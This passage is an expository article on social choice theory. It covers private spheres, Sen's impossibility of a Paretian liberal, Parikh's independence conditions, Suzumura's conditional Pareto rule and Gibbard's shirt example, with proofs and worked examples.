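# Independent private spheres in social choice: can each person's own domain be decided without affecting others?

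## Separate personal worlds and four meanings of independence

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, studies how a group's decisions should depend on its members' preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Most of the theory concerns matters that a group has to settle together, such as who will hold an office or how to spend a budget. But some matters seem to belong to one person, who should settle them alone whatever others would like. Economists and philosophers call the range of these matters a person's private sphere. If everyone had a private sphere and no sphere affected another, a society could let each person decide the matters in her own sphere and vote only on the rest. Theorists have argued since 1970 about whether spheres can be separate in this way, partly because "separate" can mean several things.

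Later writers quote an image from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Mill wrote that there is "a circle around every individual human being" which no government ought to overstep, whether one person, a few or the many govern. He thought that nobody with any regard for freedom would deny this, and that the real question was where to draw the line. He proposed that the circle include the part of life that concerns only the individual and "does not affect the interests of others", or affects them only by way of example. Most of what people do at home is their own business and also has no effect on others, but an evening walk may be wholly a part of the walker's own life and still upset somebody. Mill protects outward conduct only where it has no consequences "of a painful or injurious kind" for other people, and worry is painful. Read strictly,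 this condition would protect very little of what a person does if a relative worries about them, although Mill also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a prohibition.

The economist Amartya Sen brought the idea into social choice theory in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), which begins from a common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. On this view, if you would rather have pink walls than white, and everything else in society is the same, society should let you have them even if most of the community would prefer white. You should likewise have absolute freedom to sleep on your back or on your belly, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to want you on your back. Sen's paper does not specify the room, but his book of the same year refers to kitchen walls, according to *Rights Revisited, and Limited* (Salles and Zhang, 2009). *A Model for the Capability Approach*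 (2025), by the logician Rohit Parikh, paraphrases the example as a bathroom that each man may paint any colour he likes.

### What a social choice rule works on

Sen's examples compare two social states that differ in only one detail. A social state is "a complete description of society including every individual's position in ..." (Sen, quoted in Dougherty and Edward, 2022, *The Effect of Unconditional Preferences on Sen's Paradox*). For example, your walls might be pink in one state and white in the other, with everything else in both as it now is.

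Arrow's framework, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), starts from each person's preference ordering, which ranks all social states from better to worse, possibly with ties. The ordering covers every pair of states and is transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. A profile lists one such ordering for each person.

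A social choice rule is a function whose input is a profile. Salles and Zhang describe two versions. One outputs a preference for society as a whole, and the other outputs the state or states that society may choose from any given set of available states.

Majority voting on each pair of options can fail to be a rule of this kind. Suppose three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle instead of a ranking, so society has no best option to choose. In many theorems about private spheres, a cycle likewise arises where one would have expected an answer.

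Theorists usually impose conditions and then ask whether any rule meets them all. The condition of unrestricted domain requires a rule to work for every logically possible profile. Arrow imposed it because a society looks for its rule before it knows what its members will want. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers x to y, society must not choose y when x is available.

In the input, each person ranks whole social states, so your neighbour's ordering covers the colour of your walls as well as her own, and an unrestricted domain allows her any opinion about them. In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2006) make this central to their explanation of the trouble with private spheres, noting that people rank even those pairs of states that presumably belong to somebody else.

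Sen gives a person a private sphere by making her decisive over certain pairs. She is decisive over x and y if society never chooses the one she likes less when the other is available. Sen proved that when the domain is unrestricted, giving even two people one such pair each can conflict with the Pareto principle. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, explain that Sen meant x and y to differ only in some feature of the person's private domain, with all public matters the same. The formal definition doesn't require this, so it would allow your neighbour to be decisive over your walls. Salles and Zhang criticise this gap and point to a structure that does guarantee the personal aspect, in which each social state is a list with one entry for each person.

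### Aditi goes out for ice cream

Parikh's model combines lists of that kind with actions, so it can represent how one person's action affects other people. He built it for the capability approach, the theory of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that a person's well-being depends on what she can do with what she has. Parikh worries that increasing what one person can do may leave another worse off.

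The model has a finite set of agents and a set W of worlds, which are social states. Parikh represents what an agent can do by a set of functions from W to W. If agent i has the function f, she can move everybody from world w to world f(w). The number v(i, w) is agent i's value in world w, and an agent in w who has f will use it if v(i, f(w)) is larger than v(i, w). These numbers also give each agent a preference ordering, in which i ranks x at least as high as y whenever v(i, x) ≥ v(i, y).

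In Parikh's example, Aditi is at home in a world w without ice cream, and f is her walk to an ice cream shop, which changes the world to f(w). Parikh gives no numbers, but suppose the ice cream raises Aditi's value from v(a, w) = 0 to v(a, f(w)) = 5, so she goes. The walk also affects her mother, who wonders where she is and whose value falls from v(m, w) = 0 to v(m, f(w)) = −2. Parikh adds that the shop takes in a tiny bit of revenue.

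The trip has several steps, since Aditi must also order, pay and eat. If f takes her from w to x, and g takes her from x to z, then doing f and afterwards g is something she can do as well. Parikh lets her full set of actions, C_a, include all such combinations. The best she can reach from w is then

V(a, w) = the largest v(a, f(w)) for any f in C_a.

The capability approach is concerned more with V than with v. In Parikh's example, two men with the same income are at home drinking coffee and want to see a film a mile away. They have the same v, but one is disabled and can get to the cinema only at substantial cost, if at all, so his V is lower. Public services raise V. If the shop is too far for Aditi to walk and the city puts on a bus, her V goes from 0 to 5, ignoring the fare. This calculation leaves out her mother's loss of 2. The omission hardly matters for ice cream, but it would matter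 more for guns, which are among Parikh's other examples.

The Pareto principle does not settle whether Aditi's walk makes society better off, because Aditi prefers f(w) and her mother prefers w. Parikh suggests that an action which raises one person's value sharply and lowers another's mildly may be "all to the good", and compares it to taking $100 from a rich woman and giving it to a poor man. On that reasoning, 5 outweighs 2. This assumes that the numbers can be compared between people, an assumption Arrow declined to make. He wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. In his framework, the four numbers show only that Aditi would rather go and her mother would rather she stayed.

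### Parikh's two repairs

Parikh has two ways of removing the mother's worry. One is what he calls an independence condition: when agent i uses f, only i's own value can change. In symbols,

v(j, w) = v(j, f(w)) for every agent j other than i.

The mother's −2 becomes 0, and Aditi can walk to the shop without her mother worrying. Parikh says straight away that the real world is not like this. The condition also rules out the worry simply by stipulating values, without any account of what a society would have to be like for no worry to arise.

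His other repair gives each agent i a world of her own, W_i, and defines the large world as their product, W = W_1 × ... × W_n. A world is then a list w = (w_1, ..., w_n), and an action by agent i can change only the i-th entry. Parikh assumes that Sen had something like this in mind with the wall colours, since a man's bathroom is his own domain and nobody else has a say in it.

Parikh also assumes that every combination of personal worlds is possible, since he writes W as a product. This is a substantial assumption, distinct from the one about actions. He notes that it fails in Sen's best-known example, where two people share one copy of a novel and at most one of them can read it.

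Even the ice cream story has awkward spots. The product has no entry for public things, whereas Pattanaik and Xu allow for a public domain alongside the private ones. The shop therefore has to be in somebody's personal world, presumably the shopkeeper's, and Aditi changes that world when she puts her money in the till. Strictly speaking, she acts within her own world only if she buys nothing. The restriction on actions stops her from changing other people's worlds, but the result of an action that changes only her own may still depend on theirs. She gets no ice cream if the shopkeeper has gone home, just as, in another of Parikh's examples, a plan to drive to New Jersey fails if the bridge is closed.

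The larger difficulty is that Aditi's mother can mind Aditi's being out even if the mother's own world stays exactly the same, with the same chair and the same cup of tea. Aditi's being out is an entry in Aditi's world, not her mother's. (One could instead count the worry as part of the mother's world, in which case Aditi's walk does alter it; theorists disagree about which model is better.) Parikh introduces the product under the heading "Formalizing independence", but the product alone does not guarantee the condition on values. He later adds the missing assumption, that each agent's utility depends entirely on her own coordinate. His illustration mistakenly has agent 2's utility staying the same between (a, b, c) and (a, b′, c), which differ only in agent 2's entry. Under the assumption, agents 1 and 3 must have the same utility in those two worlds.

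### Four conditions

Parikh's paper thus contains three ideas of independence, and the literature on Sen's theorem adds a fourth. The four are as follows, in the notation of the product.

- Separate action: what i does changes only i's personal world. For every action f of i, every world w and every other person j, the j-th entry of f(w) is still w_j.
- No effect on others' value: when i acts, nobody else's value rises or falls. For every such f, w and j, v(j, f(w)) = v(j, w).
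- Self-regarding utility: each person's value depends only on her own world. For every person j there is a function u_j on W_j such that v(j, w) = u_j(w_j).
- Unconditional preference: a person's preference between two options in her own world stays the same whatever the others' worlds are like. If x and y are options for i, and z and z′ are two arrangements of everybody else's worlds, then v(i, (x, z)) ≥ v(i, (y, z)) exactly when v(i, (x, z′)) ≥ v(i, (y, z′)).

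The word "unconditional" goes back to the American philosopher Allan Gibbard, who proposed in 1974 that a person's special voice over a feature of her life should be guaranteed to prevail only when she "prefers its distinguishing feature unconditionally" (quoted in Suzumura 2007, *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*).

Whether separate action holds depends on what people's acts do, so it can be checked without knowing anyone's preferences. Self-regarding utility and unconditional preference are conditions on what people want, and checking them doesn't require knowing what anyone can do. The condition on others' value involves both acts and preferences, so it can hold or fail for quite different reasons.

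Separate action and self-regarding utility together give no effect on others' value. Let i use f, and let j be anyone else.

By separate action, the j-th entry of f(w) is w_j.
By self-regarding utility, v(j, f(w)) = u_j(w_j) = v(j, w).

Self-regarding utility also gives unconditional preference, with no assumption about actions.

For every z, v(i, (x, z)) = u_i(x) and v(i, (y, z)) = u_i(y), so i's comparison of x with y does not depend on z.

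### Three mothers and an umbrella

Without further assumptions the implications stop there, and small examples are enough to show it. Give the mother a choice of her own: she can sit in the garden or by the telephone. Aditi can be at home or out. All four combinations are possible, and each woman's actions change only where she herself is, so separate action holds throughout. Aditi's value is 0 at home and 5 out, wherever her mother sits. The mother might have any of these sets of values, among others:

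| | Garden, Aditi home | Garden, Aditi out | Telephone, Aditi home | Telephone, Aditi out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm mother | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Worried mother | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Mother who waits for a call | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The calm mother has self-regarding utility. She prefers the garden to the telephone by one unit and does not care where Aditi is, so the walk does not change her utility.

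In Parikh's story of the worried mother, Aditi's walk changes nothing in the mother's world, yet it lowers the mother's utility by 2 wherever the mother is sitting. Their actions are separate, but the condition on others' value fails. The mother's preferences are also unconditional, since she would rather be in the garden whether Aditi is in or out. Unconditional preference is therefore compatible with a great deal of concern about other people. It implies neither self-regarding utility nor that one person's acts leave another's value unchanged.

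The mother who waits for a call prefers the garden when Aditi is home (0 against −1) and the telephone when Aditi is out (−1 against −2). Her preference is conditional because what she wants for herself depends on what Aditi does. Such preferences are fairly common outside the family too. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) mentions school choice, where a student's ranking of the schools may depend on who her classmates would be.

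The opposite gap arises when an action changes another person's world but not her value. Suppose that the calm mother owns a blue umbrella and a black one, and Aditi borrows the blue one on her way out. The umbrellas the mother has to hand are part of her world, so Aditi's action is not separate. But if the mother does not care which umbrella she has left, the action changes nobody else's value. People do this to each other all day without anyone minding, so one might doubt that a theory of private spheres should object. A person who cares a good deal about who handles her things might answer that the intrusion itself is objectionable, whether or not it leaves her worse off.

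The condition on others' value can also hold when utility is not self-regarding. Suppose Aditi cannot leave the house, and her mother would worry if she were out. None of Aditi's actions lowers her mother's value, because none of them takes her out, so the condition holds. Separate action holds too, but the mother's utility is not self-regarding, because it would be 2 lower if Aditi were out.

Suppose that separate action holds and that each person can move her own world to any of its possible states. Then, if no one's action ever affects anyone else's value, utility is self-regarding. To see why, take two worlds w and w′ in which i's entry is the same. The other people can get from w to w′ by changing their own entries one person at a time. None of these changes affects i's value, so v(i, w) = v(i, w′). Her value therefore depends on her own entry alone.

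Parikh's independence condition is much stronger than it appears in the ice cream story. In a society where people are free to run their separate spheres, it amounts to assuming that nobody cares how anyone else's life goes. The condition excludes affection as well as nosiness. A mother whose value rose from 0 to 1 at the thought of her daughter enjoying an ice cream would violate it, as would a mother whose value fell.

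The economist Peter Hammond reached a related conclusion about rights in general in a 1995 paper, whose abstract appears on the University of Warwick's page *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights*. A society can generally respect individual rights if those rights apply to independent components of a product and each individual is indifferent to how the others exercise theirs. Except in rare special cases, it cannot respect them otherwise, with or without the Pareto principle. This indifference resembles the condition on others' value. Hammond concludes that a society can respect all rights only in exceptional cases.

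### How much each assumption rules out

Assumptions about what people want restrict the domain of preferences. With two people and two options each there are four social states, which a person can order in 75 ways if ties are allowed. In 29 of these orderings her preference over her own two options is unconditional: she always prefers one option in 13, always prefers the other in 13, and is always indifferent between them in 3. Only 3 of the 75 are self-regarding, because a self-regarding person is indifferent between any two states that differ only in the other person's world. She can therefore only prefer one of her own options, prefer the other, or be indifferent between them.

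Assuming self-regarding utility therefore rules out nearly all of the unrestricted domain, including the cases Sen's examples were about. Sen wanted you to be able to have pink walls even if your neighbours would prefer white ones. If utility were self-regarding, your neighbours would have no such preference and no reason to vote for white.

Unconditional preference is a much weaker assumption, and some models use a form of utility that guarantees it. Mori, for example, assumes that each person's utility is the sum of a part that depends on her own outcome and a part that depends on everybody else's. The worried mother's utility has this form, with 0 or −1 for her seat plus 0 or −2 for Aditi's whereabouts. Such preferences are always unconditional, because the part about other people stays the same when she compares two options of her own. Mori calls the part about her own outcome her self-regarding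 utility. In that usage the worried mother has both a self-regarding and an other-regarding utility. The stricter definition requires her whole utility to depend only on her own world, so under it her utility is not self-regarding.

Parikh calls the development in his paper "very preliminary" and his remarks on the product only a hint of what might follow. Other writers have approached the same difficulty with older tools in five ways. Sen would protect Aditi's choices about her own life and limit the Pareto principle where it threatens them. Gibbard found that private choices can clash even without the Pareto principle, and one of his remedies was to guarantee a person's choice only where her preference is unconditional. The philosopher Robert Nozick, the economist Robert Sugden and several others treat a right as control over one's own part of the outcome, so Aditi may go or stay, and society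 accepts the combined result of everyone's choices. Mori develops a view in which the mother's preferences about Aditi's life do not count in ranking social outcomes, except perhaps in setting how much weight each person's own interests receive. Saari and Petron would let a person decide alone only if her choice does not impose a strong negative effect on someone else.

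## Sen's view: protect private choices and limit the unanimity rule

Sen proved in 1970 that no social choice rule can work for every possible profile of preferences, obey the Pareto principle and let at least two people each decide one private matter. He thought these private choices were worth protecting, so he concluded that a unanimous preference should sometimes be overridden. Few economists had questioned the Pareto principle before, and economists have been responding to his argument since.

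### How little Sen asks for

Sen called his condition minimal liberalism. At least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of different states.

A society could meet Sen's condition and hardly be free. It is enough for two people in a country of millions to be decisive over one pair of states each, and a pair of states is much narrower than a private matter. Suppose that your walls can be pink or white, and that society has ten other yes-or-no questions to settle. It can settle them in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so 1,024 pairs of states differ only in the colour of your walls. To be free to choose your colour, you would have to be decisive over all of them. Sen's condition requires only one, and a majority could choose your colour in the other 1,023 cases. The theorem is strong because the condition is so weak. Any scheme that grants more liberty also meets the condition, so it runs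 into the same contradiction.

Sen proved the theorem from an even weaker assumption, that two people each have a one-way guarantee. One person, A, is sure of getting x over y if she prefers x, but has no protection if she prefers y. Another, B, has the same kind of guarantee for z over w. The only other requirement is that x differs from z and y differs from w.

The proof does not require the pairs to be private either. It uses only the fact that two people each have the final say over a pair of states, whatever the states contain. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) applies the condition to an example about state surveillance, where it would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some aspects of surveillance. Few would call this liberalism, and the paper accepts Sen's notion as sensible only where the states specify personal matters. The theorem still holds when they specify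 public matters, such as when two ministers each have the final say on one question.

### The proof

Let A be decisive over x and y, and B over z and w, and suppose first that these are four distinct states. The rule has to work for every profile, so it has to work for this one, with the best state on the left:

A: w, x, y, z

B: y, z, w, x

If society has other members, let each of them rank the states as B does. Now suppose that exactly these four states are available.

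- Society can't choose x, because everyone prefers w to x.
- It can't choose y, because A prefers x to y and is decisive.
- It can't choose z, because everyone prefers y to z.
- It can't choose w, because B prefers z to w and is decisive.

No alternative is left to choose, because the ranking forms a cycle in which w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w.

The two pairs may also have a state in common. Let A be decisive over x and y, and B over x and z, and take the profile

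A: x, y, z

B: y, z, x

with everyone else again ranking as B does. A's right excludes y, the Pareto principle excludes z, because everyone prefers y to z, and B's right excludes x. The cycle is shorter: x beats y, y beats z, z beats x. In the remaining case A and B are decisive over the very same pair, and the rights collide without any help from the Pareto principle as soon as the two disagree.

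When personal choices are separate, the simplest case is one in which A's and B's pairs share a state. If A and B have two options each and there is nothing else to decide, there are four states, and a pair that differs only in A's option always shares one state with a pair that differs only in B's. For the two pairs to have no state in common, there must be something more, such as a third option for one person or a public matter that differs between the pairs.

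Without a ranking, society could still settle each pair of states when only that pair is available, and the cycle would then cause no problem. Sen considered this approach and found only one argument for it, that people might find his three conditions irresistible. This approach fails once three or four of the states are available together and the conditions apply to that choice too, as they do above.

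### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a novel

Sen's example involves a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either a man called Prude reads it, a man called Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy Prude having to read it even more. In Suzumura's account, Lewd wants to educate a reactionary, while Prude would rather suffer through the book himself because he fears how Lewd might behave after reading it.

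Each man is decisive between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude's right excludes "Prude reads", since he would rather nobody read the book than read it himself. Lewd's right excludes "nobody reads". The Pareto principle excludes the remaining state, "Lewd reads", because both men would rather Prude read the book. This follows the three-state proof, with "nobody reads" as the state that both pairs contain.

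In this example, as Parikh notes, the full product fails because there is only one copy of the book, which rules out a fourth state in which both men read. Separate action also fails, because when Lewd has the book, Prude can start reading only by taking it from him, which changes Lewd's world.

One might hope that the whole trouble comes from the shared copy, but a second copy doesn't remove it. Give each man his own, so that all four combinations are possible, and let them rank the states like this:

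Prude: nobody reads, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, both read

Lewd: both read, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, nobody reads

Prude wants to leave his copy shut whatever Lewd does, and Lewd wants to read his whatever Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads, yet both would prefer that only Prude did. Their worlds are as separate as possible, but the conflict remains because each man cares about what happens in the other's. Parikh's model avoids the conflict only by also assuming self-regarding utility. Under that assumption, Prude would rather that only Lewd read than that only he did, because his own copy would stay shut, and the two men would no longer share a preference that could override their choices.

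### The exchange of 1971

The *Journal of Political Economy*, which had published the theorem, printed two critical comments the next year. Neither disputed the logic.

The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham denied that Sen's condition deserved to be called liberalism. Where one person's choices affect the welfare of others, they wrote, there is "no general presumption in favour of freedom of individual choice". Prude suffers if Lewd reads, so on this view a liberal has no particular reason to side with Lewd, or with Aditi when she goes out for ice cream and her mother worries. In effect, Hillinger and Lapham limited the private sphere to choices that don't change anyone else's value.

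Sen replied that their principle is then an "empty box", because it adds nothing to the Pareto principle. If nobody opposes what you want to do, you can already do it under the Pareto principle. Sen's reply relies on a stronger version of the Pareto principle than the one in his proof. The legal scholar Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that the weak version applies only if every individual prefers x to y, whereas the strong version applies if at least one does and nobody prefers y. If your neighbours are indifferent to your walls, only the strong version protects you.

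Sen wrote that a typical problem for a liberal arises when someone wants to read a book, wear a dress or express a view and other people, perhaps everybody else, think that he should not. A liberalism that doesn't address such cases doesn't address minority rights or privacy. This seems right when others only disapprove of the choice, but less clearly right when it harms them. Hillinger and Lapham wrote of effects on welfare, which Sen restated as other people's objections. A theory that uses only preference orderings can't distinguish harm from disapproval, because a neighbour kept awake by your music and a neighbour scandalised by it both rank your silence higher.

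In *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng attributed impossibility results to the use of people's rankings alone. He held that society could escape these results if it knew how strongly people felt and could compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's. Such comparisons are difficult, so he regarded liberalism as a partial solution for cases like your sleeping position, presumably because the sleeper is likely to care most.

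Ng's remedy, adding up the strength of each man's feelings, would end the deadlock over the book but override one man's private choice. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the first always has the higher total and Lewd can never get the book. Suppose Prude's values are 0 if nobody reads, −3 if he reads and −4 if Lewd reads, and Lewd's are 0, 4 and 2 for the same three states. The totals are 0, 1 and −2, so Prude has to read. If Lewd's feelings are half as strong, the totals are 0, −1 and −3, so nobody reads and Lewd loses his choice instead.

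Sen wrote in 1976 that comparisons between people were "not much of a cure" for this kind of theorem, but Suzumura later found a different use for them. He assumes that everyone agrees on who is worse off than whom in each state. A person's right to x over y then lapses if y is at least as just, meaning that the worst-off person in y is no worse off than the worst-off person in x. He proves that rights limited in this way are compatible with the Pareto principle for every possible set of such comparisons. But suppose that Lewd is worse off than Prude whatever happens to the book. "Prude reads" is then the most just state, since it is the one Lewd likes best, so Prude's right not to read lapses and he has to read. Some people will accept that Lewd's preference decides what Prude reads because Lewd is worse off, but this doesn't protect Prude's private sphere.

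Critics were still objecting to the name decades later. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, Erasmo compares the 1971 exchange with one in 1996, in which the economists James Buchanan and Dennis Mueller took part, and finds that the critics concluded both times that Sen's liberalism is rather illiberal.

### Why a unanimous preference might lose

Since the theorem's conditions can't all hold, at least one must be dropped or weakened. Restricting the domain would rule out certain rankings, and the rankings of Prude and Lewd are not far-fetched. Minimal liberalism is already close to the least protection anyone could ask for. Sen therefore chose to limit the Pareto principle, writing in 1976 of "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule" (quoted in Chang). In the same paper, he granted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot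 reject what all its members prefer.

Sen's case rests on the reasons behind preferences. Prude and Lewd both rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". Prude has no wish to read the book and only wants to keep it from Lewd. Lewd wants to read it, but he wants even more to see Prude read it. If society acts on their shared ranking, Prude has to read a book he can't stand and Lewd goes without one he wants to read. The only ground for this outcome is what each man wants for the other. The Pareto principle gives their agreement the same weight as any other, whatever the reasons behind it.

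Sen made the point about motives more generally with an example that Chang reports. Two people live in a state x. In state y, the government has taken some wealth from the second person, who is richer, and given it to the first. In state z, the government lets the first person torture the second for pleasure. Suppose each person has exactly the same utility in y as in z. Anyone who judges states by utilities alone must hold that y and z are equally good. Sen called this way of judging "very limiting". He regarded the weak Pareto principle as a mild form of it, since the principle ignores everything except utility only when everyone's rankings coincide.

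The torture example has a victim, but it is harder to find one in the case of the book. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell press this point in work that Chang discusses. They argue that when society overrides a unanimous preference, "everyone is worse off", including whoever the overriding principle was supposed to help. They take the conflict as a reason to discard principles of fairness, including liberal rights, and to judge by individual utility alone. A defender of Sen can answer that overriding Prude's preference need not make him worse off. His ranking records what he would rather have happen, not how well his life goes, and a book that Lewd reads in his own room may leave Prude's life unchanged. But if Prude is right to fear how Lewd will behave afterwards, he may be worse off. His ranking is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

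In 1970 Sen had already considered ignoring preferences that come from excessive nosiness, and had recognized the difficulties. A social choice rule takes only people's preference orderings as input, so a rule that also depended on their reasons would be a different kind of rule. The evidence about those reasons would also be indirect.

### Preferences that people ask society not to count

In 1976 Sen proposed letting people decide which of their own preferences should count. He wrote that a minimum of liberty may require that "certain parts of individual rankings should not count" in some social choices (quoted in Suzumura), and added that the people concerned may sometimes agree.

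In Suzumura's 1978 formulation, each person i has an ordering R_i and chooses a part of it, R_i*, that she wants society to count. R_i* must be transitive but can leave many pairs of states unranked. The conditional Pareto rule uses only these counted parts. If everyone counts x as at least as good as y, and at least one person does not count y as at least as good as x, society must not choose y while x is available. If everyone counts the two as equally good, society must not choose one and reject the other. The rule becomes the ordinary Pareto principle when everyone counts their whole ordering, so the paradox returns. If nobody counts anything, the rule is empty, which avoids the paradox but leaves unanimity no role. Suzumura wanted a reasonable way of trimming R_i that falls between these extremes.

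Suzumura begins with the preferences that people have over the pairs in their own rights. In the case of the book, Prude prefers "nobody reads" to "Prude reads", and Lewd prefers "Lewd reads" to "nobody reads". He then looks for a complete ranking R of the states that agrees with all of these preferences. Here only one ranking does, with "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last. A person is a liberal, in Suzumura's sense, if for some such ranking R she counts exactly those of her preferences that appear in R.

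Suppose that Prude is a liberal. He prefers nobody reading the book to reading it himself, nobody reading it to Lewd reading it, and reading it himself to Lewd reading it. Only the first preference agrees with R, so he counts only that one. Lewd is not a liberal, so he counts all his preferences. The two men's counted preferences have nothing in common, so the conditional Pareto rule excludes no state, and society gives the book to Lewd, who wants to read it. The result is the same if Lewd is the liberal and Prude is not, because Lewd then counts only his preference for reading the book himself over nobody reading it.

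The general theorem, which Suzumura credits to Sen's 1976 paper, is that if at least one member of society is a liberal, there is a social choice rule that works for every profile, respects everyone's rights under any coherent rights assignment and obeys the conditional Pareto rule. Coherence ensures that a ranking R exists. If a loop of pairs ran through several people's rights, their preferences over those pairs could form a cycle, as Gibbard found. The rights over the book contain no loop, because both pairs include "nobody reads" and no right connects the two ways of reading.

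One liberal is enough because the conditional Pareto rule rejects a state only when everyone counts a preference for the same alternative over it. The liberal counts no preference that contradicts R, so the rule can never force society to go against R, though it may break some of R's ties. Choosing by R respects every right, because R agrees with what each person wants within her own rights.

The drawback is that this leaves society with outcomes that everyone would like to change. Both men would still rather Prude had the book. The four-state profile from the proof, which Suzumura takes from the economist Julian Blau's work on meddling, shows a second drawback. In that profile R only has to put x above y and z above w, and thirteen rankings do so if ties are allowed. With one of them and A as the liberal, society chooses x, which is B's worst state. With another and B as the liberal, it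 chooses z, which is A's worst, and with a third it may choose either. The theorem guarantees that some acceptable rule exists, but someone still has to pick the ranking, and in this example that choice determines who ends up with their worst state. A and B also both prefer some other state to x, and some other state to z.

### Why hold back a preference?

Suzumura points out that a liberal never gives up a preference over her own protected pairs, so her principles do not require self-sacrifice. An active liberal decides for herself which of her preferences should count, which requires knowing everyone's rights and what everyone wants within them. A passive liberal simply wants to be liberal and leaves a well-informed umpire to construct R and restrict her preferences accordingly.

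None of this explains why anyone would want to hold back. By doing so, Prude helps to bring about "Lewd reads", his worst outcome. If he insisted that all his preferences count, and society kept to the ordinary Pareto principle, he would get an outcome he likes better. His own ranking gives him no reason to be a liberal. The reason also can't be that he cares more about Lewd's freedom than about the book, because he would then rank "Lewd reads" above "Prude reads" and the two men would never have agreed. Prude has to keep wishing that Lewd would not read the book, but also think that this wish gives society no reason to act.

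People do take this attitude. A mother may want her daughter at home all evening and still think that her worry gives nobody a reason to lock the door. A mother who was a liberal in Suzumura's sense would still count her preference for the garden over the telephone, but would not ask anyone to count her wish that Aditi stay in. The theorem assumes that such a person exists, without giving a reason to expect one. Suzumura concludes that a liberal society that keeps the Pareto principle requires people to respect and care for each other's liberty and well-being. Sen had similarly suggested in 1970 that liberty may ultimately depend more on people's values than on the rules by which they choose.

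It is also awkward that one liberal is enough. Suppose that Prude and Lewd want all their preferences to count, but a third person, the librarian, is a liberal. Even if she too would rather Prude had the book, she doesn't count that preference, so the unanimity rule doesn't apply and Lewd gets the book. Her restraint protects the two men's rights by preventing a swap that they both want.

Perhaps Lewd and Prude should be free to trade their rights. Crooked Timber's blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) reproduces a passage by the philosopher G. A. Cohen in which the two men, given how strongly they feel, agree that Prude will read the book. Cohen calls this their joint first preference, which is not quite right, since Prude would most like nobody to read it. Both men do prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Chang argues for rights that people can give up, and holds that they follow naturally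 from familiar liberal principles and leave the Pareto principle intact. On his view, a right protects a person who is willing to invoke it, and Prude would rather not invoke his if Lewd would then read the book.

The bargain is hard to enforce. Once Prude has the book, he would rather put it down than read it, and Lewd can hold him to the agreement only by watching him read or sending somebody else to watch. A society that enforced such contracts would have to supervise people's private reading, which is the sort of thing Sen's condition was meant to prevent.

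## Gibbard's conflict and the view that preferences must not interlock

Sen's contradiction depends on the Pareto principle, and he concluded that it sometimes has to give way. Gibbard showed in 1974 that private choices can contradict each other even without that principle. He gives each person control over far more than the single pair of states in Sen's version, but no more than most of us would expect a private sphere to include.

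Gibbard described a social state as a list of impersonal features together with one personal world for each person. If W_0 is the set of possible impersonal features, such as the laws or the number of hospital beds, the set of states is

W = W_0 × W_1 × ... × W_n.

Gibbard's first version of a right makes each person decisive over every pair of states that differ only in her own world. In the earlier example, society has ten public questions to settle besides the colour of your walls. Sen's condition requires protecting your choice of colour in only one of the 1,024 possible ways to settle them, while Gibbard's requires it in all of them. Gibbard's version also closes the gap that Salles and Zhang criticised in Sen's formal definition, because it gives your neighbour no right over a pair of states that differ in the colour of your walls.

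### The conformist and the non-conformist

Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and nothing else remains to be settled. Write (w, b) for the state in which the first person wears white and the second wears blue. The first is a conformist, who wants the two shirts to match, and the second is a non-conformist, who wants them to differ. The example is Gibbard's, and Suzumura and two co-authors, the economists Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik, give the two people these rankings, with the best state on the left:

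Conformist: (w, w), (b, b), (b, w), (w, b)

Non-conformist: (b, w), (w, b), (w, w), (b, b)

Each person is decisive over two pairs, so there are four rights to apply.

- The conformist prefers (w, w) to (b, w), so society can't choose (b, w).
- The conformist prefers (b, b) to (w, b), so society can't choose (w, b).
- The non-conformist prefers (b, w) to (b, b), so society can't choose (b, b).
- The non-conformist prefers (w, b) to (w, w), so society can't choose (w, w).

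No state is left to choose, and the argument does not use the Pareto principle. If both start in white, the non-conformist changes into blue and the conformist follows. The non-conformist then changes back to white and the conformist follows, so both are in white again.

The clash arises only between a conformist and a nonconformist. Two conformists would reject the two mismatched states and leave (w, w) and (b, b), either of which society could choose. There are 24 ways to rank four states without ties. In six, a person wants to match the other's shirt, in six she wants to differ, and in the other twelve she prefers one colour whatever the other wears. If all 24 rankings were equally likely, the clash would arise for one pair of people in eight.

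### Critical loops

The economist Michael Farrell identified the pattern in a rights assignment that makes such clashes possible, the critical loop. A critical loop is a sequence of states that returns to its starting point without visiting any other state twice. Somebody is decisive over each pair of consecutive states, and the pairs do not all belong to one person. The shortest critical loop arises when two people are decisive over the same pair.

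A rights assignment is coherent if it contains no critical loop. Farrell and Gibbard showed that rights are consistent for every possible profile exactly when they are coherent. If there is a critical loop, the people along it can have preferences that make each state on the loop lose to the next. If there is none, a cycle could only lie within one person's pairs, which is impossible because her own ranking is transitive.

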